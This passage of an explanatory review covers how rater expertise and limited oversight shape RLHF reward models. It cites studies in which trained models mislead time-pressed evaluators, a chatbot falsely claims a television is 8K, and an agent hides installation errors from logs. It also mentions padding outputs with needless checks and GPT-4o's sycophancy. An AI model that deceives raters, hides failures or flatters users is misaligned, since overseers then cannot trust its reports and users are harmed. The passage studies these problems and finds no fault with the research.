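With only 45 pairs, the majority's true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, and experts might do better on easier pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) says that such outcomes are very hard to predict, but also that researchers routinely form useful intuitions from earlier work. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives little support to the claim about useful intuitions when the ideas are closely matched.

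### When expert intuition can be trusted

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to explain why some experts have excellent intuitions and others do not. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying skilled professionals such as firefighters. They agreed that skilled intuition requires a situation with patterns regular enough to predict what will happen, and a person who has had enough practice with clear, prompt feedback to learn those patterns. Firefighters and nurses can often meet both conditions, but people who forecast share prices or distant political events usually cannot. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

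The outcomes of AI research are partly predictable from earlier results. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas, and its accuracy on a wider set of 1,585 pairs rose from about 51% to 77%. On the 45 pairs that the experts had judged, a version that could also search earlier papers scored 64.4%. A researcher may wait months to find out whether one idea works, and few will ever see thousands of results. This lack of feedback is a plausible reason for the experts' poor performance, though Wen and colleagues did not test this by training people.

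Mental health has similar difficulties. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues pointed out that the effects of an answer may take months or years to appear and depend on facts about the user that a rater cannot see. A reassuring message might comfort someone today but delay treatment for years, and the psychiatrist who rated it would probably never find out.

An expert can have reliable intuitions about one part of a plan and poor ones about another. An electrician learns within seconds whether a circuit works but may never hear that it started a fire ten years later. We should therefore expect experts' intuitions to be more useful for judging whether the next step will work than for judging whether the plan will cause rare or delayed harm.

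Experts can sometimes check a plan against known rules instead of relying on intuition. A pharmacist can look up whether two medicines interact, even if she has never seen a patient harmed by the combination. Researchers predicting whether a new method will work have no complete list of preconditions and effects to consult. Their weak results are therefore a poor reason to doubt the pharmacist's check, although she too may be guessing if she predicts whether the patient will follow the plan.

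### When a non-expert's verdict is not an error

Some questions about a plan have an answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion, while others are for the user to decide. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to separate them. The paper is about people who rate model outputs for training, and it distinguishes three roles that their judgements can have:

- Extension: the rater applies the standards of the system's designers to cases they have no time to judge themselves. If the designers disagree with her, they can overrule her.
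- Evidence: the rater helps the designers find out something they do not already know. It may be a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or what a community thinks, such as whether people find a phrase offensive.
- Authority: the raters' decision counts because of who they are, not because they have discovered a correct answer. Coyne compares them to a small legislature that represents the public.

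Expertise matters most when raters judge questions of fact, but a representative group of ordinary people may be better than a panel of specialists for finding out what a community thinks.

Suppose a model plans a couple's Sunday on a tidal island, which they can reach by car only at low tide. In the plan, they drive across at ten, have a picnic in the churchyard, walk eight miles around the coast, and drive back at four.

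| Question about the plan | What could settle it | Could the couple's "yes" be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the road be above water at four? | The tide table | Yes |
| Will local people mind a picnic in the churchyard? | The views of local people | Yes |
| Does the plan follow the company's policy on warnings? | The company's policy | Yes |
| Do they want to spend Sunday walking eight miles? | The couple | No, if they know what the walk involves |

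If the couple approve the plan and the road is under water at four, their approval is a false acceptance, however much they like the walk. If a professional guide rejects the plan because the coast is dull, his opinion is useful, but it doesn't overrule their wish to go. He might still know something that would change their minds, such as that the path is boggy and the walk takes six hours, because a preference can depend on a mistake about what the plan involves.

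A couple can decide how to spend their Sunday because it is their day. Coyne argues that being hired to rate a model's outputs does not in itself give a lone rater authority over the model. The raters would have to represent the population, and the designers would have to agree to give them that authority. A crowdworker who compares two itineraries for strangers therefore cannot decide which trip they should want. Her choice is only some evidence of what people like, and it may be wrong for this couple.

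Some disagreements involve both kinds of question. Whether a chatbot should always state that it is not a professional depends partly on what people want from it, so experts A and C could disagree without either having a fact wrong. But C's standard may also depend on how the reminder affects users. Making them more likely to see a doctor would be a reason to include it, while making them abandon the conversation would be a reason to leave it out. Researchers could measure these effects by following users over time.

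This distinction limits what comparisons between experts and lay people can show about errors. Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was better overall, a question that combines accuracy with length, tone and personal taste. MultiPref's overall preferences have the same limitation.

Coyne recommends rating each quality separately and choosing raters to suit each one. For the island plan, someone with a tide table would check the crossing, and the couple would say whether they wanted the walk. If the couple rate only whether the plan is good, a "yes" could mean that they like the walk, that they have checked the tide, or both.

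## How rating errors enter the reward model

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so if raters overlook a fault in a plan, the model may learn to favour plans with that fault. This depends on who the raters are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Who supplies the ratings

Developers get ratings from crowdworkers, users of their products, and paid specialists. Crowdworkers may compare hundreds of answers on subjects they did not choose. Users rate answers to their own questions, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up button, and often do so before trying the advice. Specialists work on material from their own profession, for much higher pay.

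In December 2024, contractors who evaluated Google's Gemini language models reportedly lost the option to skip prompts on unfamiliar subjects. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a TechCrunch report on the guidelines that Google passed to their employer, the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Under the old guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters had to judge the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*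 gives the example of a specialized cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. If so, the contractors were testing Gemini, not producing labels for a reward model, and the episode does not show that Gemini was trained on uninformed ratings. Test results can still affect a model indirectly if engineers use them to decide which version to keep. Google could have used the notes to give less weight to ratings from outside a rater's field, but neither outlet reports whether it did.

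By 2026, developers were also hiring specialists in large numbers. Mercor, which recruits professionals for this work, took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI, gives most of the pay figures below. These figures come largely from Mercor, which has an interest in attracting applicants. The highest figure comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

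| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12 to $25 |
| Average for AI trainers across the industry | $31 |
| Average for Mercor's experts | $111 |
| Lawyers, Mercor's advertisements | $60 to $150 |
| Doctors, Mercor's advertisements | $110 to $250 |
| Civil rights lawyers, highest advertised rate | $400 |

Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. Specialists often do more than choose between answers. A feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), describes a project in which hundreds of contractors wrote questions, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. In programming, a model can learn from whether its code runs, and developers hope such lists will provide a similar test for other kinds of work.

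A list of this kind lets raters apply a specialist's knowledge to plans she never sees. A dietitian could write that a meal plan for advanced kidney disease must not use a salt substitute containing potassium, and a rater without her training could then check for one. The rater would still miss any fault the dietitian had not thought to include.

The figures on hiring and pay don't show what share of the labels comes from specialists. A developer could employ thousands of doctors and still get most of its comparisons of treatment plans from people with no medical training. The specialists' share can determine which plan the reward model prefers.

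### From choices to scores

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each plan a score *r* and treats a rater's choice as partly random:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ converts the difference between the plans' scores into the probability that a rater chooses plan A. That probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

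In training, the developer knows the raters' choices and has to find the scores. An algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 73% of raters chose A, the best fit for that pair puts A's score 1 point higher.

The basic formula assumes that all raters are equally good at spotting the better plan. A more general version gives each rater a precision, β:

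P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A is better by 2. The probability of choosing it then depends on the rater:

| β | Chance of choosing the better plan | Kind of rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | Very precise |
| 1 | 88% | The basic model's assumption |
| 0.25 | 62% | Careless |
| 0 | 50% | Guessing |
| −1 | 12% | Usually chooses the worse plan |

### Random and systematic error

Raters make random errors when they click the wrong button, lose concentration or guess. Suppose half the raters in this example have a β of 1 and the other half toss a coin. Together they choose the better plan 69% of the time, and a reward model that treats all raters alike scores it 0.8 higher than the other plan instead of 2 higher. With enough labels, the reward model will still rank the two plans correctly.

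The exception is when raters judge some qualities more precisely than others. Suppose plan A is better than plan B by 2 because it is safer, but raters judge safety with a β of only 0.25. The reward model learns a lead of 0.5. Plan C is better than B by 1 because it is clearer, and raters judge clarity with a β of 1, so the reward model learns the full lead. It therefore ranks C above A, although A is better. Both comparisons with B were correct, but nobody compared A with C.

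Systematic errors can reverse the ranking of two plans even when raters compare them directly. For example, plan A is the earlier toilet-cleaning plan, which mixes bleach with an acidic limescale remover, and plan B uses only the limescale remover, which takes more scrubbing. Plan A looks better by 1 because it takes less work, but it produces chlorine gas, which lowers its true value by 3, so A is actually worse by 2.

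Raters who don't know about the gas choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Experts, who do know, choose it with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. If *p* is the share of labels from experts, the share of all labels that favour A is:

0.12*p* + 0.73(1 − *p*)

This falls to one half when *p* is about 0.38, so the pooled data favour the plan that produces chlorine unless experts supply more than about 38% of the labels.

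| Labels from experts | Labels that favour A | Lead that the reward model learns for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.71 |
| 25% | 58% | 0.31 |
| 38% | 50% | About 0 |
| 50% | 43% | −0.30 |
| 100% | 12% | −2.00 |

Collecting more labels from the same mix of people does not help. If experts supply 10% of them, there is an 86% chance that a majority of nine labels will favour A, the dangerous plan. With 100 labels, the chance is above 99.9%, because the group prefers A and a larger sample estimates that preference more accurately.

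Better experts would help only a little. Even if they never chose A, they would have to supply about 32% of the labels. A less serious fault would require more expert labels. If the gas lowered A's score by 2 instead of 3, experts would have to supply half the labels, because they would prefer B only as strongly as everyone else prefers A.

If experts earn Mercor's average of $111 an hour and ordinary AI trainers earn the industry average of $31, a set of labels with 38% from experts would cost about twice as much as one with none. This assumes that both groups spend the same time on each label, which is doubtful if experts check the plans more carefully.

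An "expert" in this calculation is anyone who notices the fault, which includes a cleaner who knows about bleach but not a heart surgeon who doesn't. The relevant share is the one for plans with this kind of fault. Because a reward model generalizes from many pairs, labels on other plans that mix bleach and acid would help it recognize the danger, but thousands of expert labels on tax returns would not.

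*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, describes a similar pattern in reward models for language models. These reward models often give too much weight to length and to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. The paper attributes much of this to raters' gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases.

### What a vote can repair

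A developer might ask several people about each plan to catch more faults. Suppose five raters judge plans independently, and each has a 40% chance of spotting the fault in a flawed plan. Each also rejects 13% of sound plans, about the same rate as participants in the errands study who could only read the plans. How many flawed and sound plans the group rejects depends on how many objections it takes to reject a plan.

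| Objections needed | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 50% |
| Two | 66% | 13% |
| Three (a majority) | 32% | 2% |

If each rater would catch 40% of flawed plans, a majority vote would catch fewer than a single rater. Adding raters lowers the share further, because most of them will usually miss the fault. A majority of 101 such raters would catch only about 2%. Rejecting any plan that draws at least one objection catches nearly all the flawed plans but also rejects half of the sound ones.

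Requiring two objections works better here. Under that rule, the panel rejects no more of the sound plans than a single rater does, but it catches 66% of the flawed ones. So a panel can be useful even when most of its members miss a given fault, provided the developer doesn't require a majority to object. The best number of objections to require depends on how often each rater is wrong, how common flawed plans are, and how much harm a false acceptance does compared with a false rejection.

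These figures also assume that each rater notices faults independently of the others. If all five raters know the same things, they may all notice the same 40% of faults and miss the rest. Any of the three rules would then catch 40% of the flawed plans. Adding one person with different training to such a panel could help more than adding several with the same background.

Majority voting can also strengthen a systematic error in comparisons. Suppose a developer asks five people who don't know about chlorine to choose between the cleaning plans, and keeps only the majority's choice as the label. One such person chooses plan A, the dangerous plan, 73% of the time, but a majority of five chooses it 88% of the time. The reward model then learns a lead of nearly 2 for plan A instead of 1, because voting removes random error, and only that error was making the mistaken preference look weaker.

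### Estimating each rater's reliability

If some raters are better than others, a developer can give their labels more weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate people's error rates without knowing the correct answers. The method can start with the majority's answers, estimate how often each person disagrees with them, and recalculate the answers with more weight for people who seem reliable. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to training language models. It estimates the probability that each label is correct and gives doubtful labels less influence.

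However, a rater may judge wiring plans reliably and diet plans poorly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, modeled this in RLHF by letting β depend on the pair being compared as well as the rater. To their knowledge, nobody had studied how to choose between raters in RLHF before.

They tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four artificial raters compared short stretches of behaviour, and each was precise only about a certain range of situations. For each comparison, the training program picked either a random rater or the one with the highest β for that pair. The table shows average final rewards over five runs, with standard deviations.

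| How the program chose a rater | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β for the pair | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

Choosing the right specialist more than tripled the average reward for walking. The improvement in balancing is less certain because results varied widely between runs. Some pairs also fell outside every rater's specialty. When the program prioritized pairs that were similar to each other and on which its reward models disagreed, the averages rose slightly further, to 794 and 939.

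The program had the true value of β for every rater and pair, which no developer would have for real people. Daniels-Koch and Freedman left estimating β to later work and described their preliminary attempts as challenging. The experiment shows only how much a developer could gain by knowing who the experts are.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do estimate reliability from the choices themselves, though with one number for each rater across all subjects. The method needs only the comparisons and a record of who made each one. Raters don't have to judge the same pairs. Each gets a trust value α that takes the place of β in the formula, and the method learns these values together with the scores:

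1. Start with all scores at zero and give every rater the same positive trust.
2. Take a batch of comparisons and adjust the scores to predict the raters' choices better. Raters whose trust is near zero have little influence.
3. Use the same batch to adjust trust. It rises for raters who tend to agree with the current scores and falls for those who tend to disagree. For someone whose choices look random, it tends towards zero.
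4. Rescale the trust values so that the largest is 1 or −1, and repeat with another batch.

The method adjusts scores and the trust value assigned to each rater together. If a rater's trust value becomes negative, the method reverses her choices, so a person who reliably picks the worse option provides useful information. In one walking experiment with two reliable raters and three who guessed, the average reward after 500 comparisons was 263. Replacing one guesser with a rater who consistently preferred the worse behaviour raised it to 533, although the advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

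The method also did well in a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target. With three reliable raters and one who consistently preferred the worse behaviour, the trained robot succeeded about 85% of the time. The success rate stayed near zero with a standard method that gave all raters equal weight, and was roughly half the new method's with one that filtered out suspicious labels. When the fourth rater guessed instead, the robot learned something with every method and the differences were smaller.

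All the raters in these experiments were computer programs, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people. Human raters who miss a hidden hazard also differ from a program that always prefers the worse option, because they may be right about most plans and wrong about one kind. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who chose the worse option only some of the time, the method mostly ignored that rater's choices instead of reversing them.

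### Finding the expert without an answer key

Without known answers, the method of Hosseini and colleagues uses the majority to determine which raters are reliable. The predicted probability of each choice depends only on the rater's trust value, α, multiplied by the difference in scores, so it stays the same if every score and every trust value changes sign. When three raters consistently disagree with a fourth, the model therefore fits the data equally well whether the three are right and the fourth has everything backwards, or the reverse.

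When all raters start with equal trust and all scores start at zero, the larger group prevails because each rater has the same influence on the first adjustment. After that, raters who agree with the larger group gain trust and those who disagree lose it. The researchers ran 200 simulations for each of three groups of four raters.

| Raters | Runs that learned the correct order |
|---|---|
| Three reliable, one guessing | 100% |
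| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% |

With ten raters, the method found the correct order about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, but did about as well as chance when there were equal numbers of each. Its success also depended on the starting scores. When these were large random values, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one reversed.

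Suppose the one reliable rater is a chemist and the other three don't know about chlorine. Most pairs of plans have no hidden hazard, and the chemist judges those much as the others do. Let the better-looking plan always lead by 1, and let it have a hidden fault in one pair in ten that lowers its score by 3, as in the cleaning example. If the reward model has adopted the lay raters' view, they agree with it 73% of the time. The chemist agrees with it 73% of the time on ordinary pairs and 12% on the dangerous ones, or 67% overall.

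The trust value that best fits the chemist's choices is then about 0.71, compared with 1 for everyone else. The method gives her choices less weight, without reversing them, because she noticed the faults. Her labels, 25% of the total, were already too few to change the result when all labels counted equally.

Allowing trust to vary by subject would not by itself solve this problem. On pairs that involve mixing cleaning products, the chemist disagrees with the other three raters most of the time. A method that estimates reliability from agreement could therefore give her a low reliability score in household chemistry.

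Identifying an expert rater requires something other than her agreement with other raters. Her qualifications are one option, although a degree in chemistry doesn't guarantee that she reads each plan carefully. Another is to test her on comparisons with known answers. According to Hosseini and colleagues, a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues estimates expertise that varies with the situation, then uses a small set of trusted labels to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

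Developers can use test pairs with known answers to quickly distinguish raters who know about a fault from those who don't. If a developer mixes in five test pairs that each hide a fault like the chlorine, the chemist chooses the sound plan in all five about 53% of the time. A rater who doesn't know about the fault does so about once in 700 attempts. But this works only for the kinds of fault the tests contain. A rater who passes five tests on missing steps may know nothing about toxic gases, and nobody can write a test for a hazard that no one involved has recognized.

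Raters also disagree about matters of taste, on which no one is an expert. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume in *PrefMoE* that raters may apply different standards, such as smoothness or efficiency in a robot's movement. Their reward model contains several scoring components and combines them differently for each stretch of behaviour. This is a sensible way to handle differences in taste, but the method doesn't use the raters' identities and can't distinguish a different standard from a mistake. If most raters prefer the bleach plan because it saves scrubbing, a developer still needs someone who knows about the gas to identify that preference as a mistake.

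## What models learn from raters who cannot check their work

A reward model that scores the bleach plan too highly causes harm only when a developer uses its scores to select plans or to train the language model that writes them. Both procedures search for whatever scores highest, including any fault that raters like.

### Choosing the top-rated plan

Suppose 10% of a model's plans contain a fault that makes them look better, such as a shortcut that mixes two cleaning products. For each request, a developer generates 16 plans, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If a plan with the fault always outscores a plan without it, the developer gets a sound plan only when all 16 are sound:

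0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19

The selected plan is therefore faulty about 81% of the time, although only 10% of the model's plans are faulty. With four candidates the figure is 34%, and with 64 it is 99.9%.

This can matter even if plans with the fault don't win every time. Suppose the scores of sound plans follow a bell curve, and the fault adds a fixed amount to a plan's score.

| Bonus for the fault | Chance that the best of 16 plans is faulty |
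|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One standard deviation | 34% |
| Two standard deviations | 61% |
| So large that the fault always wins | 81% |

Selection works just as strongly against a fault that raters always mark down. A faulty plan then wins only when all 16 candidates have the fault, which practically never happens.

RLHF has a similar effect but spreads it over many small steps. Each step makes high-scoring plans a little more likely, so more of the next batch contain the fault, even if the model has no intention to mislead. If a model learned to write exactly the plans that won in the example, 81% of its plans would have the fault after one round and nearly all of them after two. Real training is more gradual, and developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point.

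### Evaluators working against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training of this kind makes wrong output harder for people to catch. They used two tasks, question answering and programming, rather than planning. In the first, a model read a long passage from the QuALITY dataset, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of programming exercises.

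For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, a site for freelancers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than most people can read in that time. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had dropped candidates who were careless or agreed blindly with the model. So the evaluators had relevant skills and were limited mainly by time.

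The models trained on three different rewards:

- For reading, one reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments from an earlier study.
- Another reward model for reading learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

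The evaluators then judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

| Task and reward | False acceptance rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The rises of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong output about 60% more often after training. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

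Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were correct hardly more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators gave the wrong verdict on 58.5% of the reading questions after RLHF, which is worse than chance. They did not seem to be making less effort, since the programmers among them spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

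Wen and colleagues also looked at how RLHF changed the output. On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterward the evidence was more convincing, for example because it included statistics. The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the error easier to notice. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now passed more often. One program written after RLHF passed every test an evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but failed in a way that evaluators could easily spot.

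A plan could change in the same way, losing the clumsy mistakes that lead a reader to look closer. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about plans. A programmer can run a program to check it, while someone reading a treatment plan can't try it out first. Three minutes may be enough, though, to check a plan for a short errand. Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators with more time, or with more or less skill, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other settings.

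### The failed replication

A more serious objection is that the model was trained on incomplete passages. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage during RLHF. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, it judged that 86% to 88% did not. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's response, with none of the passage. A model trained this way cannot learn to be right, and its reward model cannot identify correct answers, but the model can still learn to argue better.

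Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. Using roughly the original setup, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passages, and had the language model reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

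When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model failed to improve, but not why its accuracy fell. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless attribute the whole pattern to missing information.

The researchers did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's wrong answers are still harder to catch. Even if they are, and the false acceptance rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2% as before, training could still reduce the number of wrong answers that people approve. Wrong answers fall from 51% to 28% of the total, so the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved would drop from 24% to 20%.

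The original researchers defended their setup in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that common training software also shortens long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on the full texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. The critics objected that the original paper mentioned none of this and presented its training as standard practice.

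Raters who can't check an answer against its source resemble non-experts judging a plan without the domain model, so the experiment is relevant to those non-experts. But it tested a reward that contained almost no information about correctness. Raters in the medical study by Denecke and Gabarron caught most of the errors, so a reward based on their judgements would still favour accuracy. The reading results are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

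The programming result has held up better, though nobody has replicated it. Between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on that task.

### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Even a rater with plenty of time has to predict what would happen if someone followed the advice. The adviser can influence that prediction, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this makes ratings a dangerous target for training.

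In the main example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop chatbot's information shows that none of the three on sale has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and expects a benefit of 0. If it claims that one of the televisions is 8K and she is 90% sure this is true, she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. A rating at the end of the conversation therefore rewards the false claim, even though the purchase is actually worth −1.

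Liang and colleagues call the expected benefit under the customer's own beliefs the foresight value. Their alternative is to collect the rating later, in hindsight. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate them:

1. The user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision.
2. A separate model, called the world model, works out the result, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement. It does not rely on what the chatbot said.
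3. The rater sees this result and then gives a rating.

The chatbot can still make the customer hopeful, but doing so no longer gets it a good rating if the television turns out to be the wrong one.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and raters during training. With immediate ratings in the shop, satisfaction rose while the true benefit to customers fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose. The researchers also trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and courses and found the same difference.

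The researchers then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people from Prolific. Participants had a requirement to meet and could ask about the products but not see their features. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
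|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally. Their ratings of the first chatbot had no significant relationship with how much it had helped them. A company that collected only these early ratings would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Similarly, reviewers in Si and colleagues' study of research ideas overrated the AI ideas until they saw the results.

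Training on ratings may also encourage misleading statements that are not outright lies. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and counted four habits: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. All four habits became more common on the Marketplace benchmark.

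For plans, hindsight would make up for some of the knowledge a non-expert lacks. Someone who knows nothing about chlorine would still reject the bleach plan after reading that it filled the bathroom with toxic gas. But this works only if the world model predicts the gas. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect world model is tolerable because nothing the chatbot says can change the world model's errors. Training can still favor plans that benefit from those errors. If the world model misses the hazard in a shortcut that saves work, plans that use the shortcut will keep getting good ratings, and training will make them more common.

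Checking one feature of a television is much easier than simulating six months of physiotherapy, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages. The training ratings came from a language model, so it is still unclear whether people's hindsight ratings would train a chatbot equally well.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

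After an agent carries out a plan, a rater may see only the agent's final report or a short log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF would teach an agent in that case.

In one example, an agent has to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. If the installation fails, an error appears in the log unless the agent has added a short instruction that hides errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have hidden a failure or never tried to install it.

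In a made-up example of how this can go wrong, half of all attempted installations succeed. A success is worth 6, no attempt 0, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −6 because the user will have trouble finding it.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to a rater who thinks a silent log means a hidden failure 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
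| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |

The rater thinks 10% of silent logs conceal a failure, so they value a silent log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, although its true value in this case is −6. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. Showing them would earn the higher rating only if the rater thought more than two thirds of silent logs concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues write G for the true value of what happened and G_obs for its value as judged from what the rater saw. Two kinds of error follow:

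- Overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- Underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its behaviour has a higher average overestimate (E⁺) than a reference behaviour, normally the best possible one, and also looks better to the rater. Hiding the errors fits this definition, with an average overestimate of 2.7, compared with 0 for showing them.

*Overjustification* means that the agent has a lower average E⁻ than the reference, so the rater underestimates it less, but its true performance is worse. For example, the log doesn't show by default when another package installs successfully. A suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped the installation, so the agent learns to print a long log that the user didn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. Her adviser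 learns more about that work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem concerns cases where no behaviour is best by both RLHF's measure and the true one. The agent must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the rater works out an expected value from her beliefs and chooses according to the preference formula for reward models. The researchers admit that real people don't calculate like this, but they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad.

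If its other assumptions hold, the theorem also applies to a non-expert who reads a complete plan but misunderstands it, because the rater's beliefs about what happened can be any set of probabilities, however she arrived at them. A person who sees every step of the bleach plan and believes that it ends with a clean toilet and fresh air has a mistaken belief of the same mathematical form as someone who assumes a silent log is harmless. Lang and colleagues mention that a rater might not notice a lie because she fails to observe the environment or fails to understand it, but they analyse only the failure to observe.

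The two problems are similar but need different remedies. A complete log would solve the CUDA problem, whereas more text about bleach would help a reader only if it explained the gas. Someone who gets a silent log can also notice that something is missing and become suspicious, but a reader who has never heard of a hazard won't notice that the plan omits it. Developers can try to allow for what raters don't see. In small simulations by Lang and colleagues, this led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, but it required knowing exactly what the rater believed.

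Something like overjustification may occur in plans. If raters treat visible care as a sign of quality, a model could learn to add checks and backup steps that take up the user's time without preventing any problems. No experiment has tested this directly.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, users' ratings at OpenAI conflicted with the impressions of specialist testers. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

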